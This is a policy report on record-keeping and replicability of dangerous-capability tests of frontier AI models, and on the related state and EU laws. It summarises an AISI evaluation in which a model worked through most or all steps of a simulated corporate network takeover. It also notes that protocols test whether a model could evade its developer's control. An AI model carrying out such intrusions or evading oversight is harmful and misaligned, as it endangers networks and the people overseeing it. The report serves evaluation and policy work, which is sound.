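# Keeping Records of Dangerous-Capability Tests so that Others Can Replicate Them

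## What is a dangerous-capability test, and what does it mean to replicate one?

A dangerous-capability test checks whether an AI model can do something that could contribute to mass harm, such as helping to make a weapon or attacking a computer network. Companies that build frontier models (those among the most capable) run these tests before a release, and the results affect whether they release the model and with what restrictions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, describes these tests as a key part of companies' safety policies, the voluntary commitments companies made to the White House in 2023, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

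Much of the evidence stays with the company that gathered it. An outsider who doubts a result, or wants to check it years later, has to find out what the testers did. Lawmakers in California and New York have tried to make developers keep test information detailed enough for third parties to replicate the testing procedure. How much developers would have to record depends on what a test consists of and what counts as replicating it.

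### One test from start to finish

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. The threat was an attacker who already has a foothold in a company's network and leaves the rest of the break-in to a model. As AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* explains, AISI already had "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model must break into a target and retrieve a hidden "flag". Those challenges test one skill at a time, but a real attack chains dozens of steps across many machines, so AISI wrote a longer task, a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". It has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it.

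The test also needs a model, or more exactly a checkpoint, which is one saved version of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). A developer saves many checkpoints, and the version tested may differ from the version released. A checkpoint on its own only turns text into more text. It needs a harness to attack a network. The harness is the software around the model during a test, which supplies the prompts and tools, handles memory, and runs the loop that lets the model take actions and receive the results.

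Testers also have to decide how much effort to put into elicitation, which is the attempt to bring out a model's full ability through prompting, tools, extra computation or further training. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) on each attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. For a different set of cyber tasks, described in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI allowed only 2.5 million tokens and used a simple harness. It did this to keep scores comparable over time, and it acknowledges that the choice understates what the models can do. A score therefore describes a checkpoint in a particular harness with a particular budget, and quoting it as a property of "the model" leaves out these details.

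Each attempt then produces a transcript, the full log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and the environment's responses. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, decides whether the attempt succeeded. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps; the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI limits its conclusion to small, weakly defended systems, because the simulated network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off alarms.

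In the last step, the developer compares the results with a threshold and decides about release under its own safety policy. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Opus 5.5, the company judged that the model had capabilities relating to the synthesis of non-novel chemical or biological weapons (a level it calls CB-1) but not of novel ones (CB-2). It released the model with the expanded biological safeguards it had already put on earlier models. So a developer may still release a model that crosses a threshold, and in this case crossing it determined the conditions of release.

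A threshold is also not always a number. Anthropic based its CB-2 judgement on a portfolio of tests and on weaknesses it considered disqualifying. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator thezvi complains that when Anthropic made the same judgement for a later model, readers couldn't tell what higher score would have triggered the next level. Anyone who wants to check a release decision faces this problem separately from the problem of checking the score.

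### Question sets, agents and people

Many tests are simpler than a simulated network. A question set works much like an exam, though even an exam has settings. The Virology Capabilities Test, made by the organisation SecureBio, asks a model to troubleshoot laboratory protocols. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, recount what happened when OpenAI used a version with a single right answer to pick: its models o3 and o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later ran the harder format, in which the model must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. One format showed no progress between the models and the other showed a fair amount. (OpenAI had used an early variant with slightly different questions, so the answer format may not explain everything.)

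Tests of agents, which are models that use tools over many steps, have more parts that can vary. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes these tests from its general guidance on running evaluations because they raise further questions about the agent's reliability, the design of the harness and the configuration of the sandbox (the sealed environment where the agent works).

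The guidance also leaves out red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its vulnerabilities. Expert red-teamers often have no fixed list of questions, because they decide what to try next based on the model's last answer. So two experts may well ask different questions even when both follow the same instructions correctly.

An uplift study is a human trial that measures how much access to a model changes people's performance on a task, compared with tools they already have, such as internet search. Many such studies randomly assign participants to work with or without the model. Anthropic has also run a looser exercise, in which expert teams worked through scenarios with Claude Mythos 5.2 and graders scored their reports. According to the passages that thezvi quotes, 13 of 16 participants in a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) said they could not have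 finished within 16 hours without the model. Their opinion is weaker evidence than a measured difference from a control group. A human trial also can't be rerun in the same way as a question set, because the original participants have already done the task and a second trial needs new people.

### Running a test again

In a hypothetical test, a developer writes 50 tasks in a simulated network and lets one model checkpoint try each task ten times, for 500 attempts. A grading program counts 210 successes, or 42%. The developer's policy calls for extra safeguards at 50%, so the developer releases the model without them.

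A study can be repeated in several ways, and scientists name them inconsistently. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a report that the US Congress requested, defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis. It defines replicability as getting consistent results across studies of the same question that each collected their own data. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computer scientists that awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed, bases the distinction on artifacts, meaning the digital objects behind a study, such as software and input data. Under ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), a different team has "reproduced" a result if it used the original team's artifacts, and "replicated" it if it developed its own independently. Before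 2020 ACM used the two words the other way round. It swapped them on the advice of a standards body, to match usage in other sciences.

The swap did not remove the whole difference. Applied to the invented test, the two sets of definitions come out like this:

| What someone does | National Academies | ACM, since 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own team runs the 500 attempts again | Replication | Repeatability |
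| An outside team grades the 500 stored transcripts again with the same program | Reproduction | Reproduction |
| An outside team runs 500 fresh attempts with the developer's tasks, harness and checkpoint | Replication | Reproduction |
| An outside team writes its own 50 tasks and its own harness | Replication | Replication |

The disagreement in the third row matters most here, because people who ask for a test that outsiders can replicate usually mean fresh attempts with the developer's materials. These attempts count as replication under the National Academies' definition, because each one produces a new transcript and therefore new data, but as reproduction under ACM's, because the materials are borrowed. "Repeatability" causes less trouble. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* takes the term from metrology, the science of measurement, and uses it for the same team measuring again with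 the same set-up.

To avoid the clash, this report uses plainer terms from here on. Repeating a run means the same team does it again with nothing changed. Replicating the procedure means carrying out the same test steps again, whatever the result. Replicating the result means carrying out the test again and getting a result that agrees with the first within the stated error.

That last phrase needs a number. Suppose each of the 500 attempts were an independent toss of a coin that lands on success 42% of the time. The standard error of the score would be √(0.42 × 0.58 / 500), about 2.2 percentage points. Comparing two such runs makes it √2 times larger, about 3.1 points, so two honest runs of the same checkpoint would land within about 6 points of each other 95% of the time. (The spread would be smaller if the model always solves some tasks and never solves others.)

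Now an outside team receives a good record of the test from the developer, containing the 50 tasks, the harness, the prompts, the token limits and the grading program. The team follows every step, but the only version of the model it can get is the released one, which the company trained further after the test. This version succeeds in 285 of 500 attempts, or 57%. The team has replicated the whole procedure but not the developer's result, which is 15 points away and on the other side of the company's line.

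Worse, the team can't say why. The further training may have made the model more capable, or the original run may have had a fault, such as a simulated server that kept crashing, that made 42% too low from the start. The old checkpoint would let the team settle the question, but more detail about the steps would not, since the steps were never in doubt. Without the checkpoint, the old transcripts would at least show any crashes.

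Something similar has happened with a real model. Some weeks after first evaluating Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer checkpoint of the same model. AISI reports that the newer checkpoint finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier one. Alone, this is weak evidence of a change, because a model with a fixed success rate of 45% would produce a gap of three or more between two sets of ten attempts about a quarter of the time. However, the newer checkpoint also finished a second simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier one had never finished it. This considerably strengthens the case for AISI's interpretation that later versions of one model can differ noticeably in capability.

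Nobody should expect the two scores to match exactly, even with the right checkpoint. The National Academies expect near-identical output when someone recomputes a result from the same data and code, but treat replication as a matter of degree. They also warn that a rigorous, fully reported study may still fail to replicate. ACM asks that results agree within a tolerance suited to the type of experiment, and that any differences not change the paper's main claims. When a test is tied to a release threshold, a replication can meet the first condition but not the second. For example, scores of 48% and 52% on the invented test agree well within error but lead to opposite decisions.

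### Why a system card is not enough

The public usually learns about these tests from a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. A card gives a test's name, a score or chart, and the developer's conclusion. That is rarely enough information for someone else to run the test.

Reed and colleagues chose three cards from spring 2025 that were among the most detailed of their time and compared them with the STREAM checklist. The cards were OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. None gave an example question from its chemical and biological question sets or a full account of elicitation. Anthropic used a private set of 33 questions on bioweapons knowledge but described it so briefly that a reader could not tell whether it tested recall of facts or the ability to plan. Because the set is private,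 outsiders can't put the same questions to the model again. The sample is small and the comparison is more than a year old, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed.

Public reports of AI tests in general have the same gap. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 100,000 published results, most of them unrelated to dangerous capabilities, and looked for the few settings needed to re-run a test. At least one was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and metric. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported on the same model and test, the outside parties reported 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers reported none.

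Developers leave out some details deliberately, and with reason. Details of a weapons test could help someone misuse a model, and published questions can leak into the training data of later models, which spoils them as a test. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent third party such as a government institute, and print that party's statement in the card. They also concede that others may not be able to replicate every result even from a highly detailed card, because the model version, the harness or the test itself may be private. The developer may still have all of these on file, but a reader of the card cannot find out whether it does.

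## What did the replicability clause say, and what became of it?

A developer may keep on file the details it leaves out of a system card, but if the file is voluntary, the developer can also record little in it or delete it. California's legislature tried to make the file compulsory with SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which was the first bill with a replicability clause. The clause would have required a developer to keep information about its dangerous-capability tests in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". The two houses passed the bill on 28 and 29 August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. New York's legislature later put nearly the same words into a bill that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, then dropped them in an amendment that she signed in March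 2026.

### The clause, phrase by phrase

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, along with some expensive modifications of them. Before releasing such a model, or putting it to work inside the company, the developer had four duties. It had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. It had to record the tests behind that assessment. It also had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to make sure that people could trace harmful actions to the model that took them. The replicability clause, section 22603(b)(2), is the single sentence that sets out the second duty.

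The sentence begins with a duty to record "as and when reasonably possible". This can be read as a rule about timing, under which the developer should write things down during the test or soon after, not reconstruct them once somebody complains. It can also be read as an excuse for gaps. An expert red-teamer who improvises for two days can leave a complete log of the conversation, but hardly a complete account of why each question followed the last. The qualifier comes after "record" and before "retain", so it most naturally applies only to making the record. On that reading, a developer could not discard a record because storing it for years was impractical. Because of the veto, no court ever had to decide how to read the qualifier.

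The clause required the developer to record information on the "specific tests and test results used in the assessment". The developer had to keep both the scores and the method on file, so a general statement that it ran some biology questions would not be enough. But the duty covered only the tests that the developer used in its pre-release assessment. If a company tried five harnesses and based its assessment on one of them, it could argue that the clause did not cover the other four, even though an outsider could see from the discarded runs how much the score depended on the harness. The bill also required developers to re-evaluate their models' capabilities every year, but the clause did not clearly cover tests run for that purpose.

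The retention period was as long as the model was available for commercial or public use, plus five years. If a developer released a model in March 2025 and withdrew it in March 2028, it would have had to keep the records until March 2033. This period is hard to apply to two kinds of model. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and keep them, so the model may remain in public use indefinitely and the five years may never start. The period is also unclear for a model that a company uses only internally. The duty to record applied to such a model, because the bill covered any use beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance. But the model never goes on the market, and the bill doesn't specify when the five years would start in that case.

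The last phrase requires enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure. In the invented test with 50 tasks, the developer's record would have satisfied the clause because the outside team could carry out all the steps, even though the team got a different score. A developer that had kept the transcripts and the grading program but thrown away the harness would not have satisfied it, because an outsider could regrade the old attempts but could not make a new one.

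The drafters probably meant "the testing procedure" literally. Elsewhere in the same section, a developer's safety and security protocol (its written safety plan) had to identify a testing procedure for judging whether the model posed an unreasonable risk, and the clause seems to refer to that procedure. A duty to produce replicable results would have been much harsher, because it would have made developers liable for bad luck and later changes to the model as well as for bad records.

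The clause leaves two things vague. First, it is unclear whether the developer had to keep the model as well as the paperwork. "Information on" a test would be an odd way to describe a copy of the weights, so the natural reading is that the developer had to keep written detail, such as tasks, prompts and settings. But nobody can repeat a test of a particular checkpoint if that checkpoint no longer exists. Second, the clause sets no level of skill for the third parties. A record that is clear to a professional evaluation team may be useless to a capable programmer who has never run an agent test.

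### Who could have read the records?

The mention of third parties makes it sound as though outsiders would receive the records. thezvi took it that way in *Guide to SB 1047*, a commentary on a nearly final version of the bill: "We also get to examine and replicate the safety test results."

The text the legislature passed does not support this. The clause required the developer to keep the information but not to show it to anybody. The guide's short summary also says that developers must publish their test results, which section 22603 did not require. In a later line-by-line reading of the bill, thezvi paraphrases the clause more carefully, saying that the developer records its results and procedures "to allow for outside replication". That is close to the wording, though it leaves open whether any outsider could obtain the record.

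Where the drafters wanted someone to have access, they wrote it down:

- The Attorney General could see the unredacted safety protocol on request.
- The Attorney General could also see the unredacted report of the developer's yearly audit.
- The outside auditor, whom developers had to hire every year from 2026, could see whatever unredacted materials the audit required.
- The public would get redacted copies of the protocol and the audit report.

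The section grants access several times, but not to the test records. The ordinary inference is that the drafters did not mean to grant access to those records.

So the "third parties" in the clause are best understood as a standard for how much the developer must write down. The bill referred to third parties in the same way for the safety protocol, which had to state its requirements clearly enough for the developer "or a third party" to tell whether the developer had followed them. Similarly, a landlord might have to keep wiring diagrams that any electrician could follow, without having to show them to every electrician who asks.

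The auditor is the only outsider who would probably have seen the records. The audit covered compliance with the whole section, including the replicability clause, so the auditor would have had to judge whether the files were detailed enough. But the auditor could have done so just by reading them, and had no duty to rerun any test. The Attorney General would have received a yearly compliance statement with the outcome of the developer's assessment and a description of the testing behind the statement. In a lawsuit, the Attorney General could presumably have demanded the files, and the "quality and rigor" of a developer's documentation was one factor in deciding whether it had taken reasonable care.

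Enforcement before an accident was weak. thezvi points out that late amendments confined the large fines to violations that caused harm or created an imminent risk. If a developer kept very poor records but had no accident, a court could therefore order it to do better but could not fine it. The clause would have mattered most after a disaster, when a court asked what the company had known and how it had found out.

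### The veto and the next California bill

Newsom objected to the bill's foundations. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the successor bill, quotes the central passage of his veto message. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, that developers should adopt safety protocols, and that bad actors should face enforceable consequences. But he would not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", and he wanted a framework that could keep pace with the technology.

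Nothing in that passage concerns test records, and a governor who wants regulation to rest on evidence about what models can do has some reason to like a rule that preserves such evidence. The clause failed because a veto rejects the whole bill.

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, which published its final report in June 2025. SB 53, by the same senator, Scott Wiener, was meant to carry out the group's recommendations. The committee describes SB 53 as a narrower, "light-touch" bill that relies on transparency. The committee's analysis covers the draft of 8 July 2025, and its list of developers' duties does not include keeping test records that third parties could follow. The closest duty was for every large developer to publish a safety protocol describing, among other things, how far its assessments of catastrophic risk and of how well its safeguards worked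 were "reproducible by external entities".

SB 1047 required a developer to have a record that met a standard, whereas the July draft required it to publish a statement about reproducibility. A developer that wrote "outsiders cannot reproduce our assessments" would have complied with the draft. The committee acknowledges that the bill set no particular standards for the plans and only required developers to explain "whether and how" they dealt with catastrophic risk. A public admission that outsiders cannot reproduce the assessments still has some value, because journalists and customers can compare companies' answers, but it would not help someone who wants to repeat a test five years later and finds no record of it.

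The draft had one retention duty of its own, which required a developer that redacted part of a published document to keep the unredacted information for five years. This would preserve what the company wrote for publication and then removed, but not a harness or a set of prompts it never planned to include.

Legislators amended the July text further before passing it. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), a page on a bill-tracking site, lists seven rounds of amendment between 27 February and 5 September 2025, and Newsom approved the bill on 29 September. Some of the later changes were unfavourable to outsiders. In September, according to the same Assembly committee, legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed risk assessments of models in internal use from the public disclosure requirements. The enacted law, which is now in force, has no replicability clause.

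### New York's version

New York's legislators started on their own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, before SB 53 took shape. They reissued it as a new "print" each time they amended it, and the wording of the replicability clause changed between the first print and the one that became law.

In the first print, Assembly bill 6453, the New York State Legislature applied the clause to the tests and results used in "any assessment of the frontier model". Developers assess their models on arithmetic, translation, coding and politeness, and the clause, taken literally, would have covered all of these assessments, including those with no connection to mass harm.

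The final print of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), S6953-B, narrowed the clause to assessments "required by this section or the developer's safety and security protocol". Yet the section itself never explicitly requires a developer to assess its model, so the duty to keep records depended almost entirely on the protocol, which the developer writes. California's bill, by contrast, made the assessment a separate duty and attached the record to it.

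That gave companies some control over how much they had to record. A developer that ran ten kinds of test but wrote only four into its protocol could claim that the other six needed no record. This control was limited, because the protocol had to describe in detail how the company tested for an unreasonable risk of critical harm, including whether someone could misuse or modify the model and whether the model could evade its developer's control. Still, a cautious lawyer might advise a company to promise less in the protocol and run the additional tests informally.

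In other respects New York's clause was tighter than California's. Developers had to keep records for as long as the model was "deployed" plus five years, and deployment included the developer's own use of the model, except for training, evaluation and legal compliance. The retention period was therefore clear even for a model that never left the company. The Attorney General could seek up to $10 million for a first violation of the section and up to $30 million for a later one, depending on severity. On paper, a company could be fined for a thin test record even if its model never did any harm.

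The first print had capped fines at 5% of what the developer had spent on computing to train its frontier models, or 15% for repeat violations. The flat caps in print B were lower only for developers that had spent more than $200 million, so the change favoured the biggest developers.

The loss of the audit mattered more for the clause. The first print required large developers to hire an independent third party every year to check their compliance, with access to unredacted materials. Print B has no such requirement, so a summary that lists yearly audits among the requirements of the law Hochul signed is describing the earlier text. Print B entitled the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division to see the safety protocol on request, redacted only where federal law required it, but gave nobody a similar right to the test records. It therefore kept the demanding standard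 of detail but removed the only outsider with a routine reason to check whether a developer met it. A company could have kept inadequate files for years before anyone noticed, most likely during a lawsuit about something else.

### The amendment, and eight days in March

The legislature passed print B in June 2025. According to Wiley Rein's law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 after negotiating with lawmakers for a second bill to amend it. Lawmakers introduced the second bill on 6 January 2026, as A9449 in the Assembly and S8828 in the Senate, and Hochul signed it on 27 March.

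Section 2 of the amendment, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (A9449), repeals the whole article that print B had created and replaces it with a new one. The new article has no replicability clause. It does require developers to keep for five years whatever they redact from a published document, a duty like the one in the July draft of SB 53.

The stated reasons for the rewrite include no complaint about test records. The law firm Wiley Rein describes the rewrite as bringing New York closer to California's new law, with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue and the same language on published safety frameworks. The amendment opens with legislative findings that call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures" because some developers publish too little. These findings concern disclosure to the public and the government,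 and they don't explain why lawmakers removed a duty to keep files. The most likely explanation is that lawmakers used California's law as their template, and it had no such clause. Someone in the negotiations may have objected to the clause, but no such objection appears in the findings or the firm's account.

The dates leave it unclear whether Print B was briefly in force before the amendment postponed it. Print B was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which was 19 March 2026, counting from 19 December 2025. Hochul had not yet signed the amendment by then. Section 3 of the amendment moves the start to 1 January 2027, and section 5 makes that change effective "immediately", which means on 27 March. Neither section backdates the change.

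On a plain reading, the original act, including the replicability clause, was therefore in force for eight days, from 19 to 26 March. The opposing argument is that a court might treat the act as though it had never started, because the legislature rewrote its starting date. The text does not settle the question. Wiley Rein gives 1 January 2027 as the date the law takes effect and does not discuss the gap.

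The answer makes little practical difference. The duties applied before a developer deployed a frontier model, so they would most clearly have covered a company that released a new one during that week. It is doubtful that they also covered models already in use on 19 March, because the time before deployment had passed. Once the amendment postponed the act, the clause no longer required a company to keep a file it had started.

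Under section 5, the repeal in section 2 takes effect on the same date as the original act, which is now 1 January 2027. Until then, the old article, including its replicability clause, is a signed law that has been postponed. It is due to take effect and be replaced at the same moment.

### Michigan and Minnesota

Legislators in two other states have proposed versions of the clause. Representative Lightner introduced House Bill 4668, the Michigan Legislature's *artificial intelligence safety and security transparency act* (2025), on 24 June 2025. Minnesota's House File 4532 followed on 23 March 2026. The Minnesota entries below are based on a machine-written summary on the bill-tracking page *HF4532*, from track.mn, so the bill's exact wording may differ.

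| Bill | Tests the developer must record | How long it keeps the record | Yearly outside audit | Largest fine for a bad record alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Those used in the pre-release assessment | While publicly or commercially available, plus 5 years | Yes | None |
| New York RAISE, first print | Those used in any assessment of the model | While deployed, plus 5 years | Yes | 5% of computing cost, then 15% |
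| New York RAISE, as signed in 2025 | Those used in assessments that the section or the protocol requires | While deployed, plus 5 years | No | $10 million, then $30 million |
| Michigan HB 4668 | Those used in an assessment of critical risk | 5 years | Yes | $1 million per violation |
| Minnesota HF 4532 | Those used to assess the model | While deployed, plus 5 years | None in the summary | $10 million, then $30 million |

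Michigan's wording differs from the others in several small ways. It requires enough detail for "qualified third parties" to replicate the testing, so a developer may write for experts. California left open how much skill to assume. Michigan also omits "as and when reasonably possible", which gives a developer less room to excuse gaps. Records must be kept for five years, but the wording doesn't say when that period starts. If the period starts when the developer makes the record, a developer could discard the evidence about a model's release after five years, even if the model stays on sale for six.

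Michigan's bill also comes closest to having someone review the test records. The auditor would get all the materials that a developer produces to comply with the act, including those records. But the auditor must report only on whether the developer followed its own protocol, whether the protocol was clear enough to judge, and whether the developer broke the rules on false statements and redactions. Because the replicability clause is not on that list, an auditor could receive a useless test record and have no duty to mention it, unless the developer's own protocol had promised something better.

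Another provision in the Michigan bill resembles the reproducibility item in the July draft of SB 53. In its protocol, a developer would have to identify the parts it believes contain enough scientific detail for others to assess its methods independently, and name the experts who can see unredacted versions. A company that shows its full protocol to nobody would have to say so. The printed bill records no step after its referral to the House Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced, and its duties were to begin on 1 January 2026, which has passed.

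Minnesota's bill closely resembles New York's print B, with the same fines and retention period, but it covers far more people. According to track.mn, the bill counts as a developer anyone who has trained at least one AI model, with no minimum for computing power or cost. If that is accurate, a student who trains a small image classifier for a course would have to keep test records that a stranger could follow before using the classifier. Keeping those records could easily take the student longer than building the model, whereas it would be a modest extra expense for a laboratory that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model.

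The bill would also let people harmed by a violation sue for damages, which print B expressly ruled out. That might give outsiders a way to get the records, because a claimant can usually demand relevant documents from the other side, though only after someone has been hurt. The House referred the bill to its commerce committee four days before Hochul signed the amendment that removed the same clause in New York. In May 2026 track.mn still listed the bill as in committee.

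## What must developers keep under today's rules?

The replicability clause was vetoed in California and is being removed in New York, so American developers in December 2026 have much narrower duties to keep records. Laws in California, New York and Illinois make them keep certain documents that they publish or that an auditor writes for five years or more, but none covers the working files of a test. The European Union asks for far more detail about tests and sets a retention period of ten years, but much of that detail comes from a voluntary code of practice.

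### What a developer blacks out

California's SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new frontier model (AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025, an unofficial copy of the enacted text). If the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it counts as a large frontier developer, and its report must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A large frontier developer must also publish a frontier AI framework that describes how it assesses and manages those risks.

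The developer may redact either document to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. If it does, it must describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns allow, and it "shall retain the unredacted information for five years". This is the only retention duty SB 53 places on developers.

Suppose the developer in the invented network test publishes a report that gives the 42% success rate but blacks out a paragraph about the kind of network the tasks imitate. The developer must keep that paragraph for five years. It can delete the tasks, the harness, the prompts and all 500 transcripts immediately after publication, because they were never in the report.

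This gives a developer a reason to write less. A company that drafts a long appendix on its methods and then redacts most of it has to justify the redactions and store the appendix. The law requires only summaries, so a company can avoid both duties by writing two lines instead. A lawyer would notice this, but it is hard to tell from outside whether any company drafts its reports with it in mind.

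SB 53 does not require developers to keep their assessments of models that they use only internally. Large developers send summaries of these assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. They do not publish the summaries, and the law's duty to keep unredacted information applies only to documents that a developer publishes.

Smaller frontier developers formally have the same retention duty, but their transparency reports need only cover basics such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A report limited to these basics contains little to redact and no information about tests.

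New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same sentence on redactions. Public.Law's copy of the codified section, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, gives its effective date as 1 January 2027. California requires a framework that describes how the developer "approaches" each topic, whereas New York requires one that describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. This difference could matter slightly, because a more detailed framework would probably contain more that the company wants to redact and therefore has to keep.

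Neither law states when the five years begin. Publication is the natural starting point, because the redaction exists from that day. On that reading, a company that revises its framework every year has a separate five-year period for each version.

### Illinois and the audit report

SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats the five-year rule for redactions and also requires large frontier developers to keep audit reports. From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit whether it complies with the act's main section. (A company that becomes a large developer later has 90 days.) The developer must keep an unredacted copy of the auditor's report "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years".

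It isn't clear which model that phrase refers to. The audit examines a company's compliance over a year, and the company may have several frontier models on the market. The period might run from the withdrawal of the models that the audit covered. It might also run from the day the company no longer deploys any frontier model, in which case a company that always had one deployed could never discard a report. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes the rule in almost the same words as the act, so it leaves both readings open. Given that ambiguity, a cautious company would keep every report.

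Illinois also defines deployment more narrowly than New York's repealed clause did. In Illinois, deployment means making the model available to a third party, so the five years can start while the company still uses the model internally.

An audit report must be kept for a long time, but it would be of limited help to somebody who wants to repeat a test. It must describe the audit's methodology and the nature of the information that the auditor reviewed. It could confirm, for example, that the auditor read the logs of the network test, but it would not reproduce them. The act also doesn't require anyone to keep the auditor's working notes, which it mentions only to exempt them from public-records requests if they reach the state.

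Illinois also requires large developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". Researchers could collect these summaries automatically and compare scores across companies. But the format doesn't help them replicate a score if the harness that produced it no longer exists.

### Penalties, and promises that could bind

A developer that fails to keep what these laws tell it to keep will probably not pay a fine for that failure alone. The penalty section of New York's amended act covers large developers that:

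- fail to publish or transmit a compliant document,
- make a false or misleading statement that the act prohibits,
- fail to report a safety incident, or
- fail to comply with their own framework.

California's list is the same, and Illinois adds failure to have the yearly audit done. None of the three lists includes failure to keep records. The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation. In the other two states, it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. An attorney general could argue that a redacted document is not "compliant" unless the developer has kept the original, but that argument is weak, because publishing a document and storing its unredacted version are separate acts.

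Illinois has a partial remedy. An auditor checks whether the developer complies with the section containing both retention duties, and must describe any material deviation. The developer must then publish the auditor's report, with redactions, and send it to the state. The public could therefore learn that a company had thrown away its unredacted material, even if no court could fine the company for it.

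The item about frameworks could do more to preserve test records, because it can make a developer's own commitment to keep them enforceable. Suppose a large developer writes in its framework that it keeps the harness, settings and transcripts of every dangerous-capability test for five years after release. If it deletes a harness in the second year, it has failed to comply with its own framework, and all three states could seek a penalty.

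None of the three laws requires a developer's framework to include a promise to keep detailed test records. They list ten topics that a framework must cover, including capability thresholds, the use of outside evaluators, security for model weights and internal governance, but not record-keeping. The closest requirement is to describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice. If a recognised testing standard required detailed records and a developer adopted it without reservation, its framework could include the promise that way.

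A promise such as "We document our evaluations" would be hard to enforce, since even a single page counts as documentation. A promise that states which files the company keeps, and until when, would be much easier to enforce, which gives the company's lawyers a reason to prefer the vague one. The company can also withdraw a promise later, as long as it publishes the changed framework and a justification within 30 days. The laws do not settle whether it may then delete files that it stored under the old version.

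A large developer might also violate these laws if it told the public that outsiders could repeat its tests from its files when it had already deleted the files, because that could be a materially misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. All three laws excuse statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so an honest mistake about an archive would probably not be a violation.

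New York could also add detail by regulation, because Section 1429 of the New York State Legislature's amendment lets a new office within the Department of Financial Services adopt rules to implement the act. The office could presumably use that power to set the day on which the five years begin. It may also consider further "reporting or publication requirements". The act's examples of these include information after a safety incident and the sharing of plans and protocols. They don't include keeping records, but the list is not exhaustive.

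A rule that made developers publish more about their tests could also require them to keep the original of any extra material they redacted. However, the duty to keep redacted information covers documents published to comply with section 1421, and it might not cover a document published only because of a rule under section 1429. The office would therefore be wise to address retention in the same rule.

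### The European file

The European Union's AI Act imposes a binding duty that no American state now imposes. Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model (the company that develops it or puts it on the market) to draw up technical documentation and keep it up to date. The documentation must cover the testing process and evaluation results, and the provider must give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

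Annex XI of the EU's AI Act lists what a developer's technical documentation must contain. For models with "systemic risk", it must include a detailed description of the evaluation strategies and results, with the criteria and metrics. The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries systemic risk. The threshold in the American state laws is ten times higher.

Article 53 sets no retention period, but Article 54 does for companies based outside the Union. These companies must appoint an authorised representative inside the Union, who must keep a copy of the Annex XI documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. This rule covers the large American developers, whether or not they have signed the Code of Practice.

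*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* specifies what developers should do to meet these and other duties. Its safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out commitments for providers of models with systemic risk. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep a detailed description of the evaluations they conducted, "including their results and strategies", for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. They must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments, so that they can show the AI Office that they followed the code. The measure doesn't state how long to keep the records of these decisions, and signatories need not assemble them until the office asks.

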